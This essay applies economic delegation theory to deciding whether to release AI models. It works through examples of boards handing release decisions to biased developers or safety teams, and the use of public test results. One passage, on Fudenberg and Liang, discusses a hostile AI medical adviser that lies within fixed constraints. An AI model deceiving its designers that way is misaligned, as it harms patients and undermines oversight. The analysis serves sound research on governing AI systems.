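# Delegating go/no-go decisions: how much discretion to give a biased expert over releasing an AI model

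## Delegation to a biased expert, and what changes when the choice is yes or no

Delegation theory is the branch of economics that studies how much freedom a person in charge (the principal) should give an expert (the agent) who knows more about which decision is right but wants something slightly different. The principal can fix in advance which choices the agent may make, and then let the agent pick among them. Allowing more choices lets the agent use more of what they know, but also gives them more room to follow their own preferences over the principal's.

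Economists have used the theory to study price caps on monopolies, spending limits on government agencies and ceilings on tariffs. Deciding whether to release an AI model has much the same structure, because a board or a government holds the authority while a safety team or a developer knows more about what the model can do. The theory fits poorly in one respect, because its best-known results concern actions on a continuous scale, such as a price or a budget, while a release decision is usually yes or no.

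### The model

The agent has a private signal, which is information that the principal lacks and that no rule can refer to. In the simplest version, the signal reveals the state, the fact on which the right action depends. Bias is the difference between what the agent and the principal would choose given the same information. It need not involve bad faith. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the example of a regional manager who gains from running a larger division and so wants more factory capacity than headquarters does. In the basic model, the principal knows the size of the bias but not the state.

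The delegation set is the set of actions from which the principal lets the agent choose. It can range from a single action, which means the principal has in effect decided alone, to every action, which leaves the agent free to choose any of them. Economists call it interval delegation when the set has no gaps, so the agent may choose anything between two limits. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) defines the problem as choosing the set that gives the principal the highest expected payoff, given that in each state the agent will take whichever permitted action the agent likes best. This minimises the principal's average loss, so someone who cares mainly about the worst case would rank the sets differently.

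The results depend heavily on two further assumptions. One is that the principal cannot pay the agent according to what the agent chooses. In *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, Amador and Bagwell (2013) point to legal rules that bar such payments between a regulator and a regulated firm, and to social or ethical objections in other settings. When their trade model allows payments between governments, a simple ceiling on tariffs remains best if the payments are wasteful enough, but governments can improve on it if the payments are efficient.

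The other assumption is commitment, meaning that the principal keeps to the announced rule after learning what the agent chose. A numerical example shows why this is harder than it sounds.

### The standard example

Let the state be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The principal wants the action to equal the state, while the agent wants it to be higher by b = 0.1. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action and its own ideal.

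A principal who decides alone can do no better than choose 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. If the agent decides freely, the action is always 0.1 too high, so the loss is 0.0100 in every state. Full delegation therefore removes 88% of the loss, even though the agent is biased.

The best rule, which does slightly better again, lets the agent choose any action up to a cap of 1 − b, here 0.9. In states up to 0.8, the agent takes its ideal action and the principal loses 0.01 as before. In states above 0.8, the agent would like more than 0.9 but has to settle for 0.9. For the principal, that action is 0.1 too high when the state is 0.8, exactly right when it is 0.9, and 0.1 too low when it is 1. The average loss in these states is a third of what it would be without the cap, and the overall loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.0087.

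The best cap is 0.9 because that is what the principal would choose knowing only that the agent had picked the cap. The agent picks it when the state is between 0.8 and 1, and the average of those states is 0.9. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state the general condition: the best cap is the principal's own favourite action, given that the state is high enough for the cap to bind. The cap removes the agent's bias in the highest states, but the principal gives up the agent's knowledge of them. If the cap is too low, the principal gives up too much of that knowledge. At 0.8, the loss is back to 0.0100, the same as with no cap.

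Removing actions from the middle of the permitted set does not improve on the cap. Suppose the principal forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent who wanted 0.45 now chooses 0.4, which helps the principal, and an agent who wanted 0.55 chooses 0.6, which hurts. When all states are equally likely, these shifts average to zero, but they add scatter, which increases squared losses. This gap raises the principal's expected loss by about 0.0007, half of what the cap had gained. Jain and Roy prove that no other set beats the cap either. For any set, the expected loss is at least what it would be if the loss in each state were the smaller of b² and the squared distance from a single common action, and the cap attains that bound.

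The table also gives the principal's average loss for larger biases. The third column shows the loss without commitment, from a formula in Jain and Roy.

| Bias b | Principal decides alone | Principal hears advice, then decides | Agent decides freely | Agent decides up to the cap 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
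| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The cap is useful mainly in the middle rows. At b = 0.1 the agent hardly needs one. From about b = 0.29 upwards, a free agent is worse than no agent, but a capped agent is still well worth having. At b = 0.5 the cap has fallen to 0.5, the action the principal would have taken without the agent, and beyond that point the principal should ignore the agent.

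The third column shows the value of commitment. Suppose the agent chooses 0.7. A principal who knows that the bias is 0.1 can work out that the state is 0.6, and will want to change the action to 0.6. But an agent who expects this will ask for more, and the choice then no longer reveals the state. The agent's choice becomes what economists call cheap talk, advice that binds nobody. With b = 0.1, the agent can credibly convey only whether the state is above or below 0.3. The principal then chooses 0.65 or 0.15, and loses three times as much as it would by giving the agent full discretion. When the agent's bias is this small, committing not to override its choice matters far more than setting the right cap.

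### When an unbroken range is best

Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in 1977. By Amador and Bagwell's account, Holmström gave conditions under which a best set exists and worked through examples. Most of these considered only single intervals, on the ground that interval delegation is common in practice. For one example with squared losses, Holmström also proved that an interval does better than every other kind of set. Much of the later work is about how far that result extends.

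Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, kept squared losses but let the bias vary with the state. They found that with enough disagreement, the best rule jumps from one action to another. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave conditions for interval delegation that cover a much wider range of biases, and showed that the conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their test using a quantity called the backward bias. At state θ, this is the agent's ideal action minus the average of the principal's ideal actions over all states up to θ, with the difference multiplied by the probability that the state is no higher than θ. If the resulting curve bends upwards throughout, the best set is an interval or a single action.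 In the standard example the curve is θ²/2 + bθ, which bends upwards for any bias b.

It is easy to build a case that fails. Suppose the agent's ideal action is θ and the principal's is 3θ − 1. The two agree when the state is one half, but the principal wants a much stronger response to the evidence in either direction. The backward bias is now θ − θ²/2, which bends downwards, and the best delegation set has two actions, −0.25 and 1.25. Both lie outside the range the agent would choose from freely. Forced to choose between them, the agent picks the one the principal prefers, and the principal's average loss is 0.19, compared with 0.33 if the agent chose freely. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, recover the general condition from Melumad and Shibano's setting: two extreme actions are best when the principal's ideal responds more than twice as strongly to the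 state as the agent's does, and lies below the agent's at the bottom of the scale and above it at the top.

So a two-action menu is not a problem in itself, but in this example the principal chose which two actions to put on it.

The likelihood of different states matters too. If the bias is constant, Ball and Gao's condition for an interval is that the likelihood of states must not fall too quickly as one moves up the scale, though a smaller bias allows a steeper decline. Amador and Bagwell go beyond squared losses. If the agent leans upwards and the disagreement with the principal depends only on the action taken, it is broadly enough that higher states are at least as likely as lower ones and that the agent's payoff curve is never more than twice as sharply bent as the principal's. They apply this to the World Trade Organization, whose members agree on ceilings for tariffs and very often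 charge less, as an agent would under a cap that binds only in some states.

All of this assumes that the agent already knows the state and that the agent's preferred action depends on it. Ball and Gao show that if the agent has to work to learn the state and the bias is small, the best set of permitted actions has a cap and also a gap around the action the agent would choose without learning it. Ruling out that action gives the agent more reason to learn the state. The problem is worse if the agent wants the same action in every state. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) points out that no interval can then draw out what the agent knows, because the agent will pick the same point in it every time.

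### A release decision has two actions

When a company considers releasing a model, the principal may be the board, with the safety team as its agent, or a government, with the developer as its agent. One developer can easily be both principal and agent, relying on its own testers while answering to a regulator. The direction of the bias depends on the agent. A developer that earns money from a release will tend to say go sooner than a government would like, while a safety team may well say go later than its board would.

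An organisation chart may not show who actually decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They argue that real authority depends on who has the information. A board that cannot interpret the test results and signs whatever the safety team recommends has delegated the release decision without setting any limits, even if its charter reserves that decision for the board.

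If no-go is 0 and go is 1, a cap of 0.9 forbids release and a cap of 1 forbids nothing. Only three delegation sets are possible: go alone, no-go alone, or both. With either of the first two, the principal has made the decision, and with the third, the agent has full discretion. In the standard example, the cap helped because it lowered the agent's choice in the top fifth of states and left the rest unchanged. A cap cannot do that here because there is no action between no-go and go. The principal of the timid expert could choose where to place the two actions, but a board cannot.

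Bias also takes a different form in a go/no-go decision. In the standard example, the agent's choice is off by b in every state where the cap does not bind. In a go/no-go decision, the two parties choose the same action most of the time and disagree only when the evidence is middling. Each has an approval cutoff, the lowest level of evidence of safety at which it says go. Suppose a board wants to be 95% sure that a model is safe and the developer is content with 85%. The disagreement interval is the range between those two figures, where the developer would say go and the board would say no-go. Outside it, the developer's bias does the board no harm. How much the bias matters therefore depends on both the width of the interval and how often the evidence falls inside it.

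Something like the old theory can still apply to the cutoff, since a cutoff, unlike a release, can move by small amounts. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) shows that in a related yes/no problem, a menu of cutoffs serves as the delegation set. A principal can also add actions by permitting tiers of access between no release and full release.

Someone designing an arrangement for releases has these questions to settle, roughly in this order:

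1. Should the principal hand over a single go/no-go decision at all, given that the only alternative is to decide without the agent's private signal?
2. If both parties can see some of the test results, in which cases are those results clear enough for the principal to decide, and which should go to the agent?
3. If the agent sets the approval cutoff, how low may it go?
4. How many release tiers should the agent have to choose from?
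5. What changes when the agent can also wait, and gather more evidence before saying go?
6. Over a long run of decisions, how can the principal limit the agent's discretion and check how the agent has used it?
7. How do the release rules that AI companies actually have compare with the answers?

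## Deciding whether to hand over a single go/no-go decision

Suppose a board must decide whether to release one AI model and has no test results it can read for itself. The developer has run private tests. The board can say go, say no-go or let the developer choose, but it must pick one of these before it learns what the developer found.

### Two cutoffs and the gap between them

Suppose the model is either safe or unsafe, the board gains G from releasing a safe model and loses L from releasing an unsafe one, and not releasing is worth zero. If the model is safe with probability μ, the expected value of releasing it is μG − (1 − μ)L. This is positive when μ exceeds L/(G + L), which is the board's approval cutoff. A board that wants to be 95% sure treats an unsafe release as 19 times as bad as a safe release is good. A developer content with 85% treats it as about 5.7 times as bad. The developer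 may lose as much as the board from an unsafe release and still have a lower cutoff, because it gains more from a safe one.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses this structure for officials such as social workers, who see an algorithm's prediction and also have information the algorithm lacks. Xu assumes that both parties would release a model they knew to be safe and hold back one they knew to be unsafe. Without that assumption, there may be no cutoff. A developer who would release the model whatever the tests showed adds nothing useful to the decision, and letting it decide means releasing every time.

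The board loses much more from some disagreements than from others. It loses 2G on average from a release at 85%, G at 90% and nothing at 95%. This loss is greatest at the developer's cutoff. Lowering that cutoff further adds cases worse than any already in the disagreement interval, so the board's total loss grows faster than the interval does.

### Why only three rules are useful

The board cannot write a rule that depends directly on the developer's private signal. A short proof shows that it can do no better than always releasing the model, never releasing it, or letting the developer decide. It gains nothing by asking for a graded safety report and releasing with a probability that depends on the grade, or by honouring a "go" only some of the time to counter the developer's eagerness to release.

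Under any rule, each report the developer can make leads to some probability of release, so the developer is effectively choosing from a menu of probabilities. It picks the highest, h, if its signal makes it want a release, and the lowest, l, otherwise. It never picks anything in between, so the board may as well remove those options.

Now let A be the board's average gain from releasing in the cases where the developer wants to go, with all other cases counted as zero. Let N be the same thing for the cases where the developer does not. The board's expected payoff from the menu is hA + lN, which can also be written as

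(1 − h) × 0 + (h − l) × A + l × (A + N).

The three weights are never negative and add up to one, and they multiply the payoffs from never releasing (0), full discretion (A) and always releasing (A + N). Every menu's payoff is therefore a weighted average of these three payoffs, so no menu can do better than the best of the three rules. A fourth rule, releasing exactly when the developer would rather not, can't be implemented because the developer would say the opposite of what it wanted.

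The argument holds even if the board doesn't know the developer's cutoff, because A and N can be averages over all the cutoffs the developer might have. Frankel and Kartik (2023), in *A Result on Optimal Deterministic Allocation Rules*, prove that lotteries are unnecessary in a wider class of yes/no problems. Their agent may be of many types, some of which want acceptance and some of which want to avoid it. Some types may also be able to take actions that others cannot, as when only some developers hold a particular piece of evidence. An agent facing a yes/no decision cares only about which action brings the higher chance of acceptance, not how much higher it is. The principal can therefore move every probability to 0 or 1, keeping their order, without changing the agent's behaviour.

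The three-rule result depends on there being a single decision and no public evidence. If both sides can see test results, the board can choose which of the three rules to use based on those results, and with many decisions it can ration approvals.

### Where discretion stops

A numerical example shows how abruptly the answer changes. Let s be the probability that the model is safe given everything the developer knows, and suppose s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The board gains 0.4 from a safe release and loses 0.6 from an unsafe one, so its expected gain from a release is s − 0.6, and it wants to release only when s is above 0.6. The developer uses a lower cutoff, c.

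Never releasing gives the board 0. Always releasing gives it −0.1, because s averages 0.5. Full discretion gives the average of s − 0.6 over signals above c, multiplied by the probability of such a signal, which comes to (1 − c)(c − 0.2)/2. If the developer shared the board's cutoff, the board would get 0.08, the most it can get. At c = 0.4 the board gets 0.06, because one time in five the developer releases a model the board would have held back, with an average loss of 0.1 each time. At c = 0.2 the payoff is zero, and below that the board should keep the decision and not release.

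The board's best rule is to give the developer full discretion for every c between 0.6 and 0.2, and none once c falls below 0.2. Near that threshold, a developer with discretion releases about 80% of the time, and one without it never releases. In the standard example, by contrast, the cap falls gradually as the bias grows. Here, two directors who differ slightly in how biased they think the developer is can recommend opposite rules, with no intermediate rule to settle on.

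They should not argue over it too hard, though. The rule changes abruptly but the board's payoff changes gradually, so near the switching point the two choices are nearly equally good on average. If c turns out to be 0.15, mistakenly granting discretion lowers the board's payoff by about 0.02, and at 0.1 it lowers it by 0.045.

A cautious agent is a much smaller problem. Suppose the board delegates to a safety team whose cutoff is 0.8. The formula again gives 0.06, the same as for the developer at 0.4, but the payoff now stays positive as the cutoff rises towards c = 1. The board would have approved every release the team approves, so delegating cannot leave it worse off than never releasing, which is what it would do alone. The risk of delegating therefore depends on whether the agent leans towards the board's default or away from it. If the board's own cutoff were 0.4, it would release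 by default, and it could hand the decision to even the most reckless developer without doing worse than it would alone. The safety team would then be the risky choice, and if the team's cutoff were above 0.8, the board would do better deciding alone.

Often the board will not know c. If it thinks 0.5 and 0.1 are equally likely, full discretion is worth 0.015 on average. That is still better than nothing, but less than the 0.035 it would get from a developer known to be at 0.3, because the worse of the two possible values lowers the average by more than the better one raises it.

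Handing over the decision is harder to justify if the agent might be hostile. Suppose the agent is either an ally, who shares the board's cutoff, or an opponent, who wants the reverse of what the board wants in every case. An opponent releases whenever s is below 0.6, which lowers the board's payoff by 0.18, while an ally raises it by 0.08. The board should therefore hand over the decision only if it is at least 69% sure the agent is an ally.

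*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a similar problem with an AI system that advises on medical treatment. The designer knows what share of patients need the treatment and chooses which further attributes the AI may use. The AI then reports how those attributes relate to need. A hostile system can lie, but its report has to fit the known overall rate. If 40% of patients need treatment, an honest system with the right attribute can get exactly those patients treated, while a hostile one can get the other 60% treated instead. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the best available combinations of best-case and worst-case payoff lie on a straight line between trusting the system fully and telling it nothing. A designer who gives the two cases fixed weights will therefore generally choose one of those two extremes. Nearer an even split, there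 is a third option, called a hedge point. But the designer reaches the middle ground by limiting how many patients the system can influence, and a board with one model has nothing comparable to limit.

### When a lottery does help

The proof assumed that the board wants the best result on average. Choosing a rule on that basis requires some idea of how likely different signals are, and a board facing a new kind of model may have none. It might instead look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what the board got and what it would have got if it had seen the signal itself.

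By this standard, the three-rule result fails. In the example with c = 0.4, full discretion has a worst-case regret of 0.2, when s is 0.4 and the developer releases. Never releasing has a worst-case regret of 0.4, when the model is certain to be safe (s = 1). The board minimises worst-case regret by honouring the developer's "go" two times out of three. Regret at s = 0.4 then falls to 0.133, and regret at s = 1 is the same because the board sometimes blocks a perfectly safe model.

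In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the continuous version, with the squared losses and constant bias of the standard example. They find that if the rule is fixed, a principal who looks only at the worst case should give the agent full discretion when the bias is at most one half and none when it is larger. The gradual cap disappears, even though the action is continuous. Random rules do better. At a bias of one half, one such rule lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise fixes the action at 0.25, which cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. The best random rule always allows one low default action, always forbids a range just above it, and randomises the limits of a further allowed interval above that range.

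So the abruptness of go/no-go rules comes partly from having only two actions, and can also come from how the principal treats uncertainty. The lottery is hard to recommend in practice. If the draw went against a release that the expert had approved, the board would have to block it for that reason alone and then resist drawing again.

### Asking for advice instead

The board could also ask the developer for a recommendation and keep the decision. When the decision is on a continuous scale, this is usually a mistake. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better by handing over control than by listening to the agent, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) finds that in the standard example, delegation is better whenever advice would convey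 any information.

The principal's loss from taking advice is largest, relative to the loss from delegating, when the agent's bias is small. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains Dessein's intuition that the bias in what the agent communicates is an order of magnitude larger than the bias in what the agent would decide. In the standard example with a bias of b = 0.01, the principal loses 0.0001 if the agent decides freely and about 0.0033 if the agent only advises, because the agent expects the principal to adjust every recommendation downward.

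In a go/no-go decision, the principal can accept or reject the agent's recommendation, but it cannot partly adjust it to correct for bias. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, prove that if the principal has no information of its own, advice it is willing to follow leads to exactly the same decisions as delegation. If the agent's bias is too large for the principal to follow the advice, the principal ignores it, and delegation is strictly worse for the principal.

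This follows from the quantities A and N in the proof. The board wants to follow a "go" if releasing in those cases is good for it on average, meaning A is at least zero, and a "no-go" if N is at most zero. These are also the conditions for full discretion to do at least as well as never releasing and always releasing, respectively. In the uniform example, a developer with a cutoff of 0.4 says "go" for signals that average 0.7, which is above the board's cutoff of 0.6. If the developer's cutoff is 0.2, those signals average exactly 0.6, and the board is indifferent about following a "go".

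Garfagnini and colleagues also give an example that shows how much bias a principal can tolerate. The agent sees a signal s between 0 and 1, with likelihood 2s if the project is good and 2(1 − s) if it is bad, so signals near either end are almost conclusive. Suppose the project is good with probability 0.25, and the principal gains 1 from accepting a good project and loses 1 from accepting a bad one. Without advice, the principal would reject the project. The agent has the same loss from a bad project but gains 1 + b from a good one, so it accepts when its signal is at least 3/(4 + b). Their formulas imply that the principal follows a recommendation to accept as long as this cutoff is at least one half, which allows b to be as large as 2.

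| Agent's gain from a good project (principal's is 1) | Agent accepts if the chance it is good is at least | Chance it is good, given that the agent accepts | Bad projects accepted if the agent decides | Principal's payoff if the agent decides | Principal's payoff if the agent advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 6% | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 33% | 57% | 16% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
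| 4 | 20% | 45% | 33% | −0.041 | 0 |

In the third row, the agent is willing to accept projects that are three times as likely to be bad as good, yet the principal, who wants even odds, still has no reason to overrule it. The principal sees only that the agent said yes, so it cannot pick out the doubtful cases, and among the projects the agent approves, the strong ones make up for the weak ones.

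The principal can tolerate more bias in the agent when the project is more likely to be good at the outset. With equal stakes and these signals, the agent's gain can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − 2p) times the principal's, where p is the initial chance that the project is good. The limit is 2.25 times at p = 0.1 and 6 times at p = 0.4. There is no limit once p reaches one half, because the principal would accept without the agent's advice, and a rejection from an agent who is keen to accept is worth heeding.

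With the same signals, suppose the board wants to be 95% sure that the model is safe and the developer is content with 85%. If the board starts out 80% confident, a "go" from this developer raises its confidence only to 94%, so it should keep the decision and say no. It could follow a developer whose cutoff was 90%. If the board starts out 90% confident, a "go" from the original developer raises its confidence to just over 95%, so it can hand over the decision. The disagreement interval between the board and the original developer is the same at both starting levels, so the board cannot decide whether to delegate from the interval's width alone.

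Dessein finds that when a decision lies on a continuous scale, keeping a veto typically hurts the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. But a board with a go/no-go decision and no information of its own loses nothing by keeping one, because it will use the veto only when delegating would have been wrong. Committing not to overrule the agent, which was worth more than setting the right cap in the standard example, is therefore worth nothing here.

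That conclusion treats the developer's information as fixed. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point to experiments in which the agent must work to become informed, and a principal who keeps authority gives the agent less reason to do that work. The best-aligned agent also doesn't always investigate the most. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) considers agents who differ in how certain they are beforehand. When there are two possible actions and the principal leans heavily toward one, an agent with the same beliefs will take that action without investigating, while a less certain agent may examine both. A board that appoints a safety team as confident as itself may therefore get the team's approval without an investigation.

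The equivalence also depends on there being only two actions. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof study a manager and a worker with three projects, A, B and C. In three of four states, the two want the same project. In the fourth, the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise. The manager's best rule is to allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, to allow only A and B if it is between about 52% and 70%, and to insist on A below that. Adding one action is therefore enough to bring back a middle level of discretion and to make delegation differ from advice. Just above 70%, for example, the manager gains by letting the worker choose C but would not follow a recommendation of C, since it might come from the conflict state.

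An experiment with 466 people in Amsterdam tested this. Managers who had to delegate allowed an average of 2.6 projects when the chance of agreement was 75%, 1.9 at 60% and 1.7 at 40%. When workers gave advice instead, they mostly told the truth unless interests actually conflicted, and their messages carried more information than the simpler equilibria predict. People may therefore get more out of advice than the theory predicts, but the workers were playing for about 20 euros, and a developer may have much more at stake.

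### Scoring an agent over many possible decisions

A board will often choose who makes the release decision before it knows which model is coming. It also cannot assume, as we have so far, that the agent reads its own evidence correctly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to handle both problems. The paper is about when a person should delegate to an AI system, but its arithmetic doesn't depend on the agent being an AI.

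In the framework, each decision is a gamble that the principal can accept or reject, with rejection worth zero. A decision-maker errs by accepting a gamble that loses or rejecting one that would have won. Each decision-maker's total is the sum of the amounts at stake in these errors, weighted by how likely the principal thinks each gamble and each outcome is. If the principal and agent would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's total is no higher than the principal's own.

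In the uniform example, a board that never releases forgoes 0.4 whenever the model would have been safe. This happens half the time, so the board's score is 0.20. A developer with c = 0.4 scores 0.14, with 0.108 from unsafe releases and 0.032 from safe models held back. The difference is the same 0.06 as before, so for a single known decision the score adds nothing to a comparison of expected payoffs. The score is useful because it applies whether the errors come from different values, bad judgement or both.

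In one example, Bob knows more than Alice but has different values. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice, deciding alone, would always open it. Bob knows one value that the box does not contain, but he values every outcome either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal chance. Alice would lose 1.67 on average through her own errors and 1.75 through Bob's, so she should decide for herself, because she would lose slightly more from Bob's different values than she would gain from his extra knowledge.

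Herrmann and colleagues prove that if a principal is willing to let an agent make every possible decision, then after learning how the agent thinks, the principal must agree with its preferences almost completely. Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less agreement, so a board can reasonably leave release decisions to a developer it would not trust with the company's safety budget.

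They also consider reach, meaning that the agent may face different decisions from those the principal would have faced. In another example, two people have identical beliefs and values, but one has access to two extra boxes, both good. That person averages 1.9 a box and the other 0.67, so the principal does better by delegating even though the agent is no better at deciding. Reach can also make delegation worse. A developer that controls its own releases may build riskier models than one that expects a board to look at them, and a score based on the models the board has seen would not reflect this.

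For such cases they use a different score, the losses from errors minus the gains from accepted gambles that win. This score penalizes cautious agents too heavily, because it counts rejecting a winning gamble twice, as an error and as a missing gain, but counts accepting a losing one only once. A board choosing between a developer and a safety team would do better to compare the average payoff it expects from each.

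## Using public test results to decide which cases to hand over

In the last section, the board saw no test results itself. Usually it sees some, from safety evaluations whose results go to both the board and the developer. Because both parties see this public evidence, a rule can refer to it. For each level of public evidence, the board can then choose whether to release the model, hold it back or let the developer decide.

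Under a decide-or-defer rule, the board says no-go when the public evidence is bad, says go when it is very good, and leaves the cases in between to the developer. Xu gives an example from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm assigns a risk score to each report of maltreatment. The county automatically takes up reports that score above certain thresholds, and a social worker decides the rest.

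### When the developer's check is worth having

In Xu's model, the agent's private signal has only two possible results, as when a developer privately runs one check that an AI model either passes or fails. The public evidence gives both parties a starting probability that the AI model is safe, and the developer's estimate rises after a pass or falls after a fail. Xu proves that handing over the decision makes the principal strictly better off exactly when these two possible estimates fall on opposite sides of the disagreement interval, so that both parties would choose go after a pass and no-go after a fail.

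To see why, suppose the condition fails. If the developer would take the same action whatever the check shows, the board could take that action itself. If the developer would say go after a pass and no-go after a fail, but the board would disagree with one of those choices, then the board wants the same action after either result and can take it without the developer.

Xu's proof uses a graph of the principal's payoff against the probability that the model is safe. If the principal decides, the graph is two straight lines, one for each action, which meet in a kink at the principal's cutoff. The agent's check moves the starting probability to one of two others, one lower and one higher. A straight line joins the payoffs from the agent's choices at those two probabilities, and its height at the starting probability is the payoff from delegating. When the two probabilities lie on opposite sides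 of the disagreement interval, the line passes above the kink. When one lies inside the interval and the agent would act differently on the two results, the line passes below the principal's payoff from deciding alone.

It follows that the two estimates must differ by more than the width of the disagreement interval, so an agent with a weak signal and a large bias cannot qualify. But meeting this requirement isn't enough, as an example shows.

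### An example with one edge to enforce

Suppose the board needs to be 95% confident that the model is safe before releasing it, the developer needs to be 90% confident, and the developer's check is right 90% of the time for safe and unsafe models alike. A pass then multiplies the odds of safety by nine, and a fail divides them by nine. The board needs odds of 19 to 1, so a pass is enough to satisfy it if the starting odds are above 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%. The developer needs odds of 9 to 1, so a fail stops it from releasing the model if the starting odds are below 81 to 1, or about 98.8%. The board therefore gains from handing over the decision when the starting probability of safety is between about 68% and 98.8%.

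The payoffs in the table are in units of the board's gain from releasing a safe model, so an unsafe release costs it 19.

| Chance of safety on public evidence | After a pass | After a fail | Developer's choice | Board's payoff if it decides alone | Board's payoff if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 7% | Always no-go | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 93% | 14% | Go after a pass | 0 | −0.22 |
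| 80% | 97% | 31% | Go after a pass | 0 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 68% | Go after a pass | 0 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 99.8% | 84% | Go after a pass | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 92% | Always go | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At 60%, the board loses by handing over the decision, even though the two estimates are 79 points apart and the disagreement interval is only 5 points wide. A pass raises the developer's estimate to 93%, which is high enough for the developer to release the model but not high enough for the board. The same happens everywhere between 50% and 68%, and the loss is largest just above 50%, where it reaches 0.5.

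The board needs to enforce only this lower edge. Above 98.8%, the developer releases the model even after a fail, as the board would have done on the public evidence alone. Below 50%, the developer holds the model back even after a pass. The board could therefore forbid the developer to release a model when the public evidence puts its safety below 68%, and leave every other decision to the developer.

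An override is a decision by the agent that goes against what the public evidence recommends. Releasing a model when the public evidence is at 80% is an override, because the board would choose no-go at that level. The rule allows overrides towards go from 68% upwards and towards no-go at any level. If the agent is more cautious than the board, the limit to enforce is the upper one. For example, a safety team that needs 99% confidence and runs the same check would hold back a model that failed it when the public evidence is between 99.4% and 99.9%, although the board would release the model whatever the result.

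Xu assumes that the social worker investigates too little because investigating is burdensome. If that is correct, the Allegheny rule sets its single cutoff in the right place. Such a worker does the most harm by dropping cases that the score alone would have sent for investigation, and the county keeps the decision on those cases.

If the check is less accurate, the range worth handing over shrinks quickly. At 60% accuracy, it runs only from 92.7% to 93.1%, and it disappears when accuracy falls below about 59%.

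A larger bias, however, does not move the lower edge. A developer content with 85% would release after a pass whenever the public evidence was above 39%, so the rule would have more releases to prevent, but the board would still set the edge at 68%. With a pass-or-fail check, a "go" from either developer means that the model passed. The board needs to know how accurate the check is, but only roughly how eager the developer is.

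That convenience goes away when the private evidence comes in degrees. With the graded signals of the last section, a "go" from a more eager developer is weaker evidence, so the lower edge rises from 50% for the developer who needs 90% to about 88% for the one who needs 85%. Xu's condition also becomes too strict, because the board no longer has to agree with the developer after every possible result. As in the last section, the developer's releases only have to be good enough on average.

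### Better-informed and overconfident agents

Xu finds that delegating to a better-informed agent can be worse for the principal. Suppose the public evidence stands at 60%. If the developer's check is right 80% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence only to 86%, so it says no-go and the board loses nothing. If the check is right between about 86% and 93% of the time, a pass is enough for the developer to favor release but not for the board. Above 93%, it is enough for both. A board that has to delegate is therefore worse off when the check is right 90% of the time than when it is right 80% of the time. A principal that is free to keep the decision never loses when the agent becomes better informed, because it can ignore the agent.

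This all assumes that the agent correctly combines the public evidence with its own. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people do this in an online experiment with incentives. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, with or without seeing an AI system's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the estimate was close to 0 or 1, people who saw it were less accurate than if they had followed it. Participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. The best policy was a decide-or-defer rule, which let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people.

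Overconfidence is therefore a reason to keep the clear cases even from an agent who wants exactly what the principal wants. It can also change which edges need enforcing. Suppose the developer in the example believes its check is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. If the public evidence puts the probability that a model is safe at 10%, a pass raises it to 50%, but the developer thinks it is 92% and releases the model. The lower edge now has to prevent releases even when the public evidence puts that probability as low as about 8%. When the public evidence puts it between 99.4% and 99.9%, the board would release the model even after a fail, but the developer would sometimes block it. The board now has a use for both edges, though the lower one prevents far more damage.

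### When the principal has private evidence too

The board may know things that the developer doesn't. For instance, a government may have intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI models and be unwilling to share it. In *Delegating Decisions to Experts*, Li and Suen (2004) use the term "selective delegation" for a decision maker protecting its own interests by controlling the process that experts use or by making the handover depend on its own information.

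Garfagnini and colleagues analyse the second method with a single agent. The principal and the agent each have a private signal, of equal quality, about whether a project is good. The principal rejects the project if its signal is low, accepts it if the signal is high, and otherwise hands over the decision without revealing the signal. The agent can then infer from the handover that the principal's signal was neither low nor high.

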